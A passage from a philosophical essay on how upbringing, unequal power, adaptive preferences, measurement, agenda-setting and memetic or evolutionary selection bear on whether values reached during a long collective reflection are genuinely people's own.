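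If adults left children alone, the children would still pick up values from other children or from screens, and would be even less able to examine them. Since some influence is unavoidable, the sensible question is what adults owe to children, who can't yet consent.

In an influential 1980 essay, Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to an open future. Children have some rights only in the sense that adults hold them in trust. A baby can't choose a religion or a career, but adults can violate her right to choose one by making sure she will never be able to. Feinberg discussed a 1972 case in which the United States Supreme Court allowed Amish parents in Wisconsin to take their children out of school after the eighth grade to prepare them for a life of farming and worship. The worry was that a fourteen-year-old who left school might be unprepared for any other life.

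Feinberg's standard forbids much less than a demand for consent would. Amish parents may take their children to church, teach them to pray and hope that they will stay, but may not leave them unable to do anything else. Critics such as Claudia Mills reply that no parent can keep every future open. A girl who spends her childhood practising the violin won't become an Olympic gymnast, and if her parents make her try a little of everything, she may never find out what it is like to be devoted to something. This is a good objection to keeping as many options open as possible, but a weaker one to the narrower idea that children should grow up able to reconsider what they were taught.

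On this narrower view, a value's having been instilled in childhood counts against it only if the teaching also prevented later revision. This fits the way people judge upbringings. Suppose a woman was raised Catholic, read widely at university, argued with atheists and is still a Catholic at forty. Her faith began without her consent, but it would be odd to call it imposed. It would not be odd if her parents had convinced her that she would burn in hell for reading the wrong book.

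A devout parent may object that this isn't neutral, since a child doesn't consent to being taught to question things either, and she may lose something by it. People who learned early to doubt everything sometimes say that they envy believers and can't join them. That loss is real, but people taught to question can also question the habit itself, and some do conclude that they question too much and would be happier if they trusted their church. A child taught that questioning is wicked can't easily discover that this is mistaken, because she would have to question it first. This is a reason to prefer teaching children to question, whether or not doubters live better lives.

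The ability to revise one's values is a matter of degree and is hard to measure. Most young Amish people join the church, and they do so as adults, because the Amish don't baptize infants. This could mean that they looked at the alternatives and liked their own way of life best, or that someone with eight years of schooling, whose whole family is Amish, has nowhere else to go. We can't tell which from the number who stay. (People who come to like their lives because they have no alternative raise a further problem, which has more to do with power than with teaching.) Asking those who stayed to explain why others left would be more informative.

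Esther may have a better claim than her mother to call her view her own. Ruth changed her mind because the penalties for speaking up had become too great. Esther grew up with her opinion, but by the 1920s she can read the old sermons in favour of plural marriage and visit the small groups that still practise it. If she does, and can do so without panic or punishment, then her disapproval is her own, even though it goes back to threats made to others in the 1880s.

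### Four hundred generations

Even if MacAskill's long reflection took only ten thousand years, it would span about 400 generations of 25 years each. Unless people come to live much longer, those who finish it will have been born long after it began and will not have agreed to start it. Almost everything a participant thinks about value will have started with something a parent or teacher told her.

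If the upbringing objection were sound, reflection could not continue legitimately across generations, because every generation after the first would hold imposed values. If what matters is whether people can still revise their values, each generation can in principle pass on its conclusions, as long as the next can reject them. The last generation may then hold values that would horrify the first, even though no one imposed them.

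In practice, though, the handovers would have to be extremely good. Suppose each generation has a 1% chance of closing a question, because children learn to find one answer unthinkable and nobody is left to teach them otherwise. If that chance stays the same and closed questions never reopen, the question has only about a 2% chance of still being open after 400 generations. With a 0.1% risk per generation, the chance is about 67%. The real risk is unknown, and closed questions do sometimes reopen, for example when someone finds an old book. But wrongly closing a question is an unusually hard error to correct, because people who can't take a question seriously have no reason to look into whether they should. Such a closure would be a small case of *lock-in*, a state in which values or institutions can no longer be revised.

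Children need to be taught some conclusions, even at the risk of indoctrination, because otherwise every generation would have to start from the beginning and the reflection would make no progress. Mathematicians teach a theorem with its proof, so that a student who doubts it can check. Moral conclusions don't come with proofs of that sort, so teachers would have to pass on the arguments that persuaded people and also the best ones that didn't. Mill thought people need to hear opposing arguments from someone who believes them, not just from their own teachers. If he was right, a long reflection would need communities that disagree with the majority, and children would have to be able to meet them and, when they grow up, to join them. The prison studies also support this, since many of the prisoners gave up their new beliefs once they could talk to other people.

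Even with very open teaching, the starting point would have some influence. Most people never seriously examine most of what they learn as children, so once a value becomes normal, it tends to stay normal even if everyone is free to reject it. Suppose a government forces its citizens to profess a new religion, and a century later their descendants teach it gently and allow anyone to leave. Those who stay may hold it as their own, but there would be far fewer of them if nobody had forced their great-grandparents. The outcome would be *path-dependent*, meaning that it depends on the order of the steps that led to it. So a reflection could treat all its participants fairly, and its result could still be influenced too much by earlier coercion.

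Coercion might also continue during the reflection, if someone has to enforce the rule against irreversible acts such as settling other stars. In his 1969 article, Nozick raised but didn't pursue the question of whether someone has been coerced into not doing something if earlier coercion put it so far out of reach that she never even thinks of it. Children born 3,000 years into a ban on leaving the solar system might be in this position. They might sincerely say they don't want to leave, and their teachers might take this as a finding of the reflection. To find out whether it was, the teachers would have to describe the other stars as places the children might really go, and let them hear good arguments for going from people who wanted to leave.

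## Unequal power over the process

Children who grow up unable to leave the solar system, and who sincerely say they don't want to, are rather like the fox in Aesop's fable. The fox wants some grapes, can't reach them, and decides they are sour. He changed his mind because the vine was too high, not because anyone lied to him or threatened him.

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster used the fable of the fox and the grapes to explain *adaptive preferences*, which people form by adjusting their wants to a restricted set of options. As Ingrid Robeyns notes in *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Elster thought people make this adjustment unconsciously, in response to the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. Buddhists and Stoics also try to want less, but they do it on purpose, can say why, and don't have to believe that what they give up is bad.

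Elster was arguing against utilitarians who think the right policy is the one that best satisfies people's wants. On their view, the fox loses nothing by being kept away from the grapes, since he no longer wants any. And if people could adapt to anything, every policy would satisfy them, and utilitarians would have no basis for choosing one over another. Idealizing subjectivists have a similar problem if the people whose wants they idealize have already limited those wants to what others allow them.

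Adapting to circumstances doesn't always make a value suspect. A painter who loses her sight at forty may, ten years later, care more about music than she ever did about painting. It would be absurd to say that this love of music isn't really hers. Adaptation has to do with power only when someone controls which options are within a person's reach.

Elster suggested distinguishing adaptation from learning by asking whether the change would reverse. Someone who prefers villages when she lives in a village and cities when she lives in a city has probably adapted. If she has tried both and prefers the city wherever she lives, she has probably learned something. Running this test on the children would require letting some of them leave and then asking them again, but the ban exists because settling other stars may be irreversible.

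### Whose contentment counts

In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum described women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh who were badly malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. They had apparently not been angry about this, because they knew no other way to live. After a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation, they began to demand clean water and electricity.

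Nussbaum concludes that a government shouldn't take such contentment as a reason to do nothing. She lists capabilities that everyone should have, such as being able to eat properly, get an education and take part in politics, and she discounts preferences for going without them. People don't have to use these capabilities; a woman may fast for religious reasons, for example, as long as she could eat if she wanted to.

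Serene Khader thinks critics like Nussbaum are too quick to see distorted preferences. According to a review of her book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, she objects to portraying women as mere victims of backward cultures, and wants development workers to treat them as people making reasonable choices from poor options. Suppose a woman always eats last and takes the smallest share. She may believe she deserves less food than her husband. Or she may know she needs more, but expect him to throw her out if she asks for it. In the second case, there is nothing wrong with her preferences, and a lecture on self-worth would be useless to her, but an income of her own might help.

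Khader calls her approach *deliberative perfectionism*. It is perfectionist because it relies on a conception of what people need to flourish, and deliberative because the people concerned help work out both that conception and what to do about their situation. She treats a preference as inappropriately adaptive if it conflicts with basic flourishing, and if the person formed it in conditions bad for flourishing and would probably change it in better ones.

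Either approach may lead to paternalism. Mozaffar Qizilbash points out in *Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism* that theorists who equate well-being with satisfied desires sometimes deal with adaptation by setting stricter requirements for desires. But the stricter the requirements, the more of people's actual desires a government may override. Any list of disqualifiers carries the same danger, because it gives whoever applies it a reason to ignore what other people say they want.

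When a preference is suspect, one safeguard is to add options. For example, laying a water pipe doesn't override anyone's preference, and if some women still walk to the old well because they like the company, their preference is then much better evidence of what they want. This works less well when giving one person an option takes something from another, as it may from the husband.

Nussbaum and Khader also judge a preference partly by whether it is bad for the person who has it. This test is reasonable for someone planning a water supply, since few people dispute that thirst is bad. But it doesn't help us decide whether to trust galaxy Joe, because what is good for Joe is the very thing in question.

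### Power without a quarrel

In 1974 the political theorist Steven Lukes distinguished three dimensions of power. The first is the power to get one's way in open disputes. The second is the power to keep an issue from coming to a vote. The third is power over what other people want, which can keep them from having a complaint.

Lukes discussed Matthew Crenson's study of two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago acted against air pollution in 1949, but Gary didn't until 1962. Crenson attributed much of the delay to the reputation of U.S. Steel, which dominated Gary and had to do very little to keep the subject off the agenda. Some residents may have been afraid to complain, and others may have come to see the smoke as a sign of steady work.

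People whose wants someone has shaped in this way look just like contented people from the outside. Lukes suggested watching what they do when the power over them weakens, as it did for the Czechs in 1968. But they may then face new pressures, which is also the drawback of the evidence from the Americans who went home after their release from Chinese prisons.

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas described a discussion without such distortions. Anyone who can speak may join, question any claim, introduce a new one, or express their own wishes and needs, and nobody may use force or pressure to stop them. Habermas thought that a sound belief is one that people could accept under these conditions. Lukes's account helps to detect power in an actual town, and Habermas's conditions can be used as a standard for judging what its residents agree on.

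The philosopher Bernard Williams doubted that the standard could do this. Williams (2002), in *Truthfulness, Liberalism, Critique*, a chapter of *Truth and Truthfulness*, argues that persuading people exercises power even when the arguments are good. Habermas wanted to exclude only improper power, but Williams saw no reason to think that anyone could say in general, before the conversation starts, which kinds are improper.

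### Williams's principle

Williams preferred a narrower principle, which he called the *critical theory principle*. As Williams (2005) formulates it in *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, people's acceptance of a justification doesn't count if the coercive power being justified produced that acceptance. If a king teaches his subjects that God chose him, and they believe it only because he controls the schools, he can't cite their belief to show that he rules legitimately.

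Williams recognised that it is hard to decide what "produced" means here. Most people learned geometry because the law sent them to school, so in a sense power produced their belief in Pythagoras's theorem. He therefore turned the principle into a question: would people give up the belief if they properly understood how they came to hold it? But Beth the philosopher shows what is wrong with letting them answer from all their present beliefs, since almost anything would pass. If they answered from an outsider's beliefs, the test would just repeat the outsider's opinion. Williams's solution was to imagine people starting with what they now believe and questioning it step by step. Ruth, in 1885, could have reasoned like this:

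1. She believes it is just for a man to have several wives and a woman only one husband.
2. She believes this only because the elders taught her.
3. The elders' authority to teach it comes from the same religious order that the teaching supports. If the teaching is false, they are in no position to vouch for it.
4. She can explain why the elders believe it without assuming that it is true. Their own elders taught them, and the leading men of the Church were the likeliest to have several wives.

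At this point she has no reason to go on believing the justification just because the elders say so, however sincere they are. Williams thinks she also has reason to reject the arrangement, because she already knew that it gave the elders advantages over her, and without the justification these advantages look like nothing more than power.

Williams's steps help with a question that Mele's test left open, whether Ruth's earlier values were her own. The steps give a reason to doubt that they were, but count less clearly against her later disapproval. Congress justified some of its control over Utah by citing the evil of polygamy, but its authority to govern the territory didn't depend on that. The main objection to how Ruth came to disapprove is still that people pressured her.

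Pupils' belief in geometry holds up under the same questioning, because teachers have no obvious reason to teach Pythagoras's theorem unless it is at least probably true, and their lessons show pupils how to check it themselves.

The case is harder when the powerful teach something that is both true and useful to them. Suppose a captain trains his crew to believe, correctly, that a ship in a storm needs one person whose orders nobody questions. His rank allows him to teach this, and the belief protects his rank. On Williams's principle, the crew's agreement does nothing to justify the captain's authority. But they would be foolish to conclude that they should debate orders in the next storm. They should look for better evidence, for example by asking sailors from ships where the officers argued. If the belief holds up, the crew's agreement helps justify his authority from then on, even though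 they first learned the belief from him.

So the principle can deprive a belief of support without showing that it is false. The question of whether to keep the belief is then harder to resolve if it concerns what matters for its own sake. If the captain also taught that obedience is noble whether or not it keeps ships afloat, comparing ships would not show whether he was right. The crew could ask whether people who have never served under a captain also admire obedience. That is a much weaker check, but it would at least rely on people he has not influenced.

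Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, objects that the principle applies to people whom nobody dominates. Suppose a man supports his government because it oppresses a minority he looks down on, and belonging to the favoured group has become part of how he sees himself. His support depends on the power he supports, but the government uses that power on other people. Aytac says the man is biased, and that it is a mistake to treat him as a victim of subtle coercion.

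This distinction matters for Aytac's subject, a theory of when states are legitimate. It matters less to people trying to learn from a reflection, because in either case the man's support is a poor guide to whether his government is just. But it does show that circular support isn't enough to make a value imposed.

### Someone else's score

People can also take on an institution's values without deferring to its authority. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes a relative's holiday in Europe with two friends who wore Fitbits. The friends wouldn't go to the opera because it didn't involve enough steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily targets. Nguyen guesses that they never decided that steps were more important than art or friendship.

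Nguyen defines *value capture* as a process with three stages. Someone has rich or subtle values, or is still working them out. She then spends time in a setting that offers a simple, usually numerical, version of them. Finally, "the simplified version takes over," as Nguyen put it in an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026).

His main example comes from research by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder on American law schools. Before the magazine *US News and World Report* began ranking the schools, applicants had to think about what sort of lawyer they wanted to be, because schools had different missions, such as training corporate lawyers or serving poor communities nearby. Once the rankings appeared, most applicants seemed to assume they should attend the highest-ranked school that would take them. Some had a practical reason, since employers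 also look at rankings, but most seemed to care about the rank itself. Most schools gave up their distinctive missions because these had lowered their rank and so lost them students and donations.

The editors who chose the formula didn't threaten anyone, and they may have said nothing false. People don't need an incentive to pursue a higher ranking. When the United Nations first ranked countries by human development, it published a long report explaining that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments competed to rise in it anyway, though a higher rank brought no reward.

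Using a measure doesn't always lead to value capture. A woman is still in charge of her values if she counts her steps for three months, asks whether she feels better, and stops counting if she doesn't. Nguyen also doesn't consider learning to love jazz from a friend to be value capture, because he went on to develop tastes of his own.

Nguyen finds it surprisingly hard to say what is wrong with value capture, since people buy Fitbits because they want the numbers to motivate them. In an earlier version of the paper he argued that capture violates autonomy, but he dropped the argument after reading feminist philosophers on how much other people shape everyone's values. He now objects that an institution's measures have to be easy to count and the same for everyone, so they rarely suit anybody in particular. When he took up rock climbing, he tried to advance up the standard scale of difficulty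 and was miserable. He began to enjoy it when he looked for elegant climbs instead. People who always keep to the official scale never discover that a different aim would suit them better.

If so, captured values are at most a mild case of imposition. John and Shelley can take off their Fitbits. But a law school can't ignore the rankings on its own as easily, because applicants will go elsewhere, which gives the rankings' editors real power over what legal education is for.

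Participants in a long reflection would need a way to measure progress, and the share of people who agree on an answer would be an obvious choice. Communities might then treat dissent as a failure. Nguyen's most worrying variety of value capture is *application capture*, in which people still describe their values the same way but use the measure to judge whether they are living up to them. Participants could keep saying that they sought wisdom while they worked to raise the agreement score.

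### Free votes and a fixed result

Whoever chose that score would have power over the reflection, and there are other ways to get it:

- Deciding who takes part. A reflection might admit children at sixteen or at thirty, and it might or might not appoint someone to speak for people who aren't born yet.
- Setting the order of the questions. If people settle what parents may do before they discuss what parents owe to children, the earlier answer will limit the later one.
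- Weighting the voices. One vote per person favours large communities, and one vote per community favours small ones.
- Picking the advisers. MacAskill pointed out in a 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that a handful of people at AI companies now decide the character of systems that millions consult about politics and ethics.
- Declaring the reflection finished.

An example shows how much the order can matter. Suppose three equally large groups have to decide what to do with the distant galaxies. They can settle all of them (A), leave them alone (B), or give each nation a share to use as it likes (C). The first group wants to settle them all, but would rather leave them alone than let nations quarrel over them, so it ranks the options A, B, C. The second group wants to leave them alone, but prefers national shares to settling everything because some nations would leave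 their shares untouched, so it ranks them B, C, A. The third group wants national shares and thinks leaving the galaxies alone would be a terrible waste, so it ranks them C, A, B.

They vote between two options, then between the winner and the remaining one. Every vote is secret, and everyone votes for the option she prefers.

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
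| A against B | A, by two groups to one | A against C | C, by two groups to one |
| B against C | B, by two groups to one | B against A | A, by two groups to one |
| C against A | C, by two groups to one | C against B | B, by two groups to one |

The option introduced last always wins. A chair who wants national shares can get them by proposing that the first vote be on whether to settle the galaxies or leave them alone, which sounds like a sensible place to start. No voter is misinformed or afraid, and most people would approve of each vote taken separately.

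The groups could try to outwit the chair by voting strategically. If C comes last, the first group can see that A would win the first vote and then lose to C, which the group likes least. So it votes for B in the first round, and B goes on to beat C. But the chair can foresee this. If everyone votes strategically, the winner is whichever option would beat the last one in a straight vote, so a chair who wants C puts A last.

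Allowing more votes doesn't help. Once C has won, someone can propose B, which beats C. A then beats B, and C beats A. The groups could repeat this cycle indefinitely, and the result would depend on who had the authority to stop the voting.

The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black showed that they can't arise if the options lie on a single scale, such as settling all, half or none of the galaxies, and each voter likes an option less the further it is from her favourite. With an odd number of voters, the middle voter's favourite then wins whatever the order of the votes. Talking a problem over may help people see it as a matter of more or less. But someone has to choose the scale, and a chair who asks only how many galaxies to settle excludes national shares from the discussion.

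The groups can detect a cycle easily by voting on all three pairs before they commit to anything. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the honest conclusion is that they have no collective preference yet. They might then draw lots for the order, which would be fair, but nobody should describe the outcome as what humanity turned out to value. Most questions in a long reflection would be harder to check. People can't easily go back and discuss children before parents once a few generations have grown up with the first answer. (The order in which one person meets the arguments can affect her conclusions too.)

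### How widely to spread power

Improving people's thinking can also shift power among them. In a discussion of Carlsmith's essay, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said it is clear from everyday life that early steps of "idealization" can change the balance of power in a group. Suppose a coastal village has to decide whether to enlarge its harbour, and everyone agrees to learn more first. They hire a tutor who teaches from books. The farmers are used to reading and come away with excellent arguments. The fishermen know more about the harbour, but they learned it on boats and now sound ignorant. The farmers get their way, even though everyone is better informed than before. Christiano thinks something similar can happen within one person, whose conflicting desires may gain or lose influence depending on how she chooses to reflect.

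So it isn't enough to say that people should become wiser before they decide. MacAskill's essay for Forethought on viatopia, a society on track for a near-best future, starts from John Rawls's idea of *primary goods*, such as health and freedom of thought, that rational people want whatever else they want. MacAskill looks for things that are similarly useful to a society that hasn't settled on a destination. His provisional list includes wealth, scientific knowledge and a very low risk of catastrophe, as well as keeping many futures possible and arranging discussions so that better arguments win in the long run.

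People with very different plans could support this list, but someone has to arrange what is on it. In his interview with Rob Wiblin, MacAskill treated this as one of the main open questions about viatopia. He asked how widely a society should distribute power, whether AIs and future generations should have some of it, and when and how people should make the major decisions. He compared the task to the American Constitutional Convention's, which was to set a procedure for making decisions and leave most of them to others.

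The Constitutional Convention of 1787 shows how much a procedure can affect an outcome. The delegates included no women and no enslaved people. They agreed to count three-fifths of the enslaved population when allotting seats in Congress, which gave the slave states more votes than they would have had based on their free population alone. Those extra votes helped protect slavery for decades.

MacAskill strongly favours spreading power widely. He thinks that any single ruler would probably have mistaken moral views, even after reflecting. The people who win total power are also not a random sample, since they have included Stalin, Hitler and Mao. And he expects the powerful to reflect badly, because people tend to improve their values by dealing with others whom they can't ignore. Wiblin added that this happens on a small scale to people who rise in an organisation and stop hearing objections.

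Many people who worry about human extinction favour concentrating power. If dozens of governments or companies could each release an engineered plague, the world might be safer with only a few of them, or even one. MacAskill takes this argument seriously, but thinks a world with one ruler is unlikely to reach a near-best future. For building superintelligent AI, he prefers a coalition of democracies to a single country, because its members are unlikely to all become authoritarian. If each of five democracies had a 20% chance of becoming authoritarian, independently of the others, the chance that all five would do so would be about 0.03%. The real chance must be higher, since democracies tend to fail together, as many did in Europe between the wars.

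People can accept some of the argument for concentrating power without giving anyone control of the discussion. Preventing plagues requires power over laboratories, but whoever has that power needn't also decide what people debate or when the debate ends. Keeping these powers separate is difficult because an agency that can close any laboratory in the world can probably also close a newspaper. It could cite safety as the reason, and it might be right about the danger.

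Spreading votes widely isn't enough either. The three groups voting on the galaxies had about equal power, and the chair still got the result he wanted. It would help to let any group put a question on the agenda, to change the chair often, and to let a minority reopen a decision if it can show that a different order of votes would have changed the result.

### Learning from people who know more

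Someone might object that if unequal power were enough to disqualify a belief or a value, people could learn only from those who knew no more than they did. A medical student believes thousands of things because people with power over her career told her to. Daniel went to jazz concerts because a friend knew more about music than he did.

But the student can read the journals, see whether patients recover, and finish her training at another hospital. Her teachers gain nothing if she is wrong about kidneys. Now suppose that a drug company pays her teachers and decides which trials they may publish. The lectures might be the same, and the teachers would still know far more than she does, but she would have much less reason to believe them. The inequality in knowledge is harmless in both cases, but in the second, the people who benefit from her belief also control the evidence she could use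 to check it.

As with Callard's mentor, it also matters whether the inequality is supposed to end. Nguyen thinks the friend who introduced him to jazz would have been disappointed if, ten years later, he had valued exactly the same things in it as she did.

Deferring to others about values is riskier than deferring to them about medicine. A scientist who studies pigs knows more than most people about what hurts them, so it is sensible to take her word on that, but she doesn't have the same authority on how much a pig's pain matters compared with the price of bacon. People may still follow a wiser friend's judgement on that question, perhaps because they have often come to agree with the friend in the past. But they can't check the friend's record the way they could check how many of a doctor's patients recovered, so it is especially important that they can stop deferring if they begin to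 have doubts.

Some inequalities would remain even in Habermas's ideal discussion. One speaker may be so much quicker than everyone else that she wins every argument. This needn't invalidate what she persuades people of, as long as they can go home, think it over and come back with a better reply or a better speaker. It would be different if she could also call the vote before the others had time to think of a reply.

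A long reflection might eventually depend on a small college of scholars because the arguments had become too difficult for anyone else to follow. The public would then have to take the scholars' conclusions on trust, which would be reasonable if anyone with the ability could join, a rival college were free to publish its disagreements, and the scholars had nothing to gain from a particular answer. But if the college announced that it should keep governing, and it alone examined candidates for membership, its unanimity would be very little evidence that it was right.

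## Memetic and evolutionary selection of values

People can also end up unanimous when nobody has rigged the membership. Imagine a long reflection that anyone may join, with honest advisers and a new chair every month. At the start, one person in a hundred thinks that raising a large family is the best thing anyone can do with a life. Ten thousand years later, nearly everyone thinks so. There are at least four ways this could happen:

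- People hear the arguments for large families and find them convincing.
- The idea is easy to pass on. It fits into a proverb, and grandparents enjoy repeating it.
- People who hold it have more children, and most of the children take after their parents. (Values can also spread because their holders gain more money, land or soldiers.)
- It spreads by luck. While the settlement is still small, for example, a fever happens to kill the families who disagree.

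A real change in values would probably have more than one cause. If people agree because they found the arguments convincing, their agreement is some evidence that the arguments are good. If the idea was merely catchy, their agreement is much weaker evidence, and it may be no evidence at all if the idea spread by luck or because people who held it had more children.

Luck matters most in small communities. *Genetic drift* is random change in how common a gene is, and values can drift in the same way. In a village where each child copies the values of one randomly chosen adult, everyone will eventually hold the same value. A value that 1% of the villagers hold at first has a 1% chance of becoming the one they all hold. Among billions of people, these random changes mostly cancel out, and a small but steady advantage matters far more.

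### Growing without converting anyone

A short formula gives the effect of such an advantage. Let p be the share of people who hold a value. Let a be the factor by which the number of holders grows in one generation, and b the same factor for everyone else. The share in the next generation is then

p' = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

Here p·a is the number of holders in the next generation, and the denominator is the total number of people. If 1% of people hold the value and their numbers grow 2% faster than other people's, then p = 0.01, a = 1.02 and b = 1. After one generation, the share rises from 1% to about 1.02%, a change too small for any survey to detect.

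But each generation multiplies the ratio of holders to non-holders by a/b. The ratio starts at 1 to 99, so holders equal non-holders in number after n generations, where (a/b)^n = 99. With a 2% advantage, this takes about 232 generations, or 5,800 years at 25 years per generation. With a 10% advantage, it takes about 48 generations, or 1,200 years. Both periods are shorter than a reflection lasting 400 generations, by the end of which holders of the value with the 2% advantage would make up more than 96% of the population.

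A preference for large families could spread through a population without anyone changing their mind, if every child agreed with her parents all her life and people who preferred small families had slightly fewer grandchildren each generation. A historian who looked only at the result might well think that humanity had slowly been persuaded.

How far a value spreads depends on how many children keep it, as well as how many are born. A group whose couples have six children each would triple in a generation if they all stayed, but if two in three left, it would only hold its size. Groups that make leaving hard therefore have an advantage. Suppose two groups have equally large families, but one teaches its children openly and loses a fifth of them, while the other teaches that doubt is wicked and loses one in twenty. The second group grows by about 19% relative to the first each generation,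 so if they start out equal, it will be more than five times as large after ten generations. Indoctrination can spread in this way even if no parent in either group thinks about the group's size.

Sharon Street (2006) notes in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* that natural selection explains why a trait is widespread in a population, but not why a particular person has it. If a woman from the open group loves large families, has met people who don't, and could change her mind, she has as good a claim to her value as Esther had to hers. The births explain why there are so many people like her. So this kind of selection gives no reason to say that her value isn't her own, but it does give a reason not to be impressed that nearly everyone shares it.

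### Memes

The biologist Richard Dawkins suggested in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) that ideas undergo natural selection much as genes do. He coined the word *meme* for anything that people pass from brain to brain by imitation, such as a tune, a fashion or the belief in life after death. Memes become common if people copy them often and accurately and remember them for a long time, whether or not they benefit anyone. The writer of a chain letter, for example, promises good luck to anyone who sends on ten copies and bad luck to anyone who throws the letter away. Letters with this promise reach more people than letters without it, though the promise is false.

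The psychologist Susan Blackmore, in *Gene and Meme*, describes human beings as machines for copying, varying and selecting memes. Keith Stanovich, also a psychologist, accepts much of this picture in *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004) and asks what people should do about it. Genes and memes become common because they get copied, whether or not they are good for the people who carry them. Stanovich therefore wants people to use rational thinking to find out which of their goals serve them and which merely spread well. Nobody can do this from outside all her memes, so he compares the task to rebuilding Neurath's ship, which sailors must repair at sea while standing on it.

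In *Stanovich, 'The Robot's Rebellion' (review)*, Blackmore agrees that there is no neutral place to stand, but asks why the rebels should then side with the individual when they could equally well work for the good of the ecosystem. The question is fair given her view that the inner self is a myth. Still, people can see through a chain letter without a neutral standpoint by checking it against their other beliefs about luck and the post. This method is less reliable when ideas spread in groups that protect one another, such as a doctrine and the rule that doubting it is a sin.

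In *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000), the anthropologist Dan Sperber argues that the comparison with genes fails at a more basic point, because one item can closely resemble another, and owe its existence to it, without being a copy. When one person laughs and the rest of the room joins in, the others haven't learned from her how to laugh. A student taking notes in a lecture corrects the lecturer's spelling mistakes without noticing. Much of what looks like copying is reconstruction, in which people take a hint from others and fill in the rest from what they already know and expect.

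If this is how people pick up values, a value can change whenever someone passes it on. For example, a preacher may tell his congregation to forgive their enemies, and half of them may come away intending to forgive their friends instead. Such changes can easily outweigh a small advantage in population growth. If one in twenty children in the large-family group acquires a different version of the value, the group's growth factor is 1.02 × 0.95, or about 0.97, and the original value slowly disappears.

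Sperber's criticism makes it less likely that a subtle or demanding value will become dominant without changing. But it doesn't make popularity better evidence for a value. If everyone reconstructs the command to forgive in the same comfortable way, they will agree because they find the same things comfortable.

### When popularity is worth nothing

The case for treating selection as a disqualifier can be set out in three steps:

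1. Selection makes a value more common if the value, or the people who hold it, spread faster than the alternatives.
2. A value can spread faster without being correct, and without being one that people would endorse on reflection.
3. So the fact that a value is common after selection is no evidence for it.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow. A newspaper can print a false story, but most people still treat what they read in a good newspaper as evidence. Similarly, a value's spread is evidence that it is correct if correct values are more likely to become common than incorrect ones. If correct values have a 40% chance of taking over and incorrect ones a 20% chance, then finding that a value has taken over doubles the odds that it is correct. If both chances are 40%, the odds don't change. The argument's second step therefore needs to be the stronger claim that a value's rate of spread has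 nothing to do with its merits.

Whether that is true depends on why the value spread. People who think large families are the best thing in life will have more children whether they are right or wrong, so the stronger step holds and the conclusion follows. Honesty is a less clear case. Honest people may do well because others like dealing with them, and that may be part of what makes honesty good.

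Arguments of this sort, called *debunking arguments*, hold that a belief or value loses support because its cause has nothing to do with whether it is correct. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) gives the example of a woman who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia and then discovers that she got this belief from a pill designed to produce it. She no longer has any reason to hold the belief, but she shouldn't conclude that it is false, and one baobab species is in fact native to Australia.

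### Street's dilemma for realists

Street thinks natural selection has acted rather like the pill on nearly everything people value. Creatures that took a threat to their lives as a reason to approach it, or saw no reason to feed their young, would have left few descendants. This helps explain why people everywhere value their own survival, favour their children over strangers, and think they should repay kindness. Street thinks people inherit basic tendencies to feel that something is called for, rather than moral judgements themselves. Chimpanzees seem to share these tendencies, which influence the judgements people make once they can talk and reflect. If humans had evolved more like lions, whose males often kill cubs that aren't theirs and then mate with the mothers, human morality would probably be very different.

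Street admits that the details of this history are speculative. But if it is roughly right, moral realists must explain how selection was related to the moral truth, and she thinks neither possible answer works.

Realists about value may say that natural selection shaped our values without any relation to which values are true. In that case, relying on our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides decide the course, and we would reach the truth only by extraordinary luck. The obvious objection is that people can reflect on their values and correct them. Street replies that reflection consists of judging some values by others, so if selection distorted all of them, the values we use to make corrections are distorted too.

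Alternatively, realists may say that selection favoured ancestors who could perceive moral truths. This is a scientific hypothesis, and Street thinks there is a better one. Parents who judged that they ought to feed their children tended to feed them, so more of their children survived. This explanation doesn't require the judgement to be true. Recognizing a fire helps a creature survive because fires burn, but a moral truth that is independent of everyone's attitudes can't injure a creature that fails to recognize it. The realists' hypothesis also has trouble explaining why people tend to favour their own group over outsiders, which many people now think is a mistake.

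Anti-realists can more easily explain why people correctly judge broken bones to be bad. They can say that broken bones are bad because people mind them, and that people mind them because ancestors who did so left more descendants. Since the badness depends on the minding, the match between them is no coincidence. Street counts Peter Railton's version of idealizing subjectivism as anti-realist in this sense, so her dilemma isn't aimed at the theory on which galaxy Joe has authority.

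### Replies on behalf of realism

Some realists think moral understanding, like the ability to do astrophysics, is a by-product of more general abilities that evolved for other reasons. Street replies that a faculty for perceiving independent moral truths would have to be highly specialized, and that it is as unlikely to arise by accident as an eye. This seems too quick, since much moral reasoning is general. Someone needs no specialized faculty to notice that a stranger's toothache is just like her own, but she has to begin with the thought that her own toothache matters. McKay (2023) presses this point in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, arguing that rational reflection isn't independent of evolution because it depends on a grasp of morality that people evolved before they could reflect.

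A different reply is that people's beliefs about value correlate with moral truth even though selection didn't track it. David Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, takes the challenge to be explaining this correlation. His explanation assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection led people to value things that help them survive, so if survival is good, many of the things they value really are good.

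Knut Skarsaune's *Darwin and Moral Realism* starts from pleasure and pain instead. Evolution made people value food, company and their children's welfare partly by making these things pleasant. If pleasure is usually good for the person who feels it, then evolution made these things good for people and also led people to think they are good. If pleasure isn't usually good, or pain isn't usually bad, then most of what people believe about value is probably false anyway, and realists should admit this.

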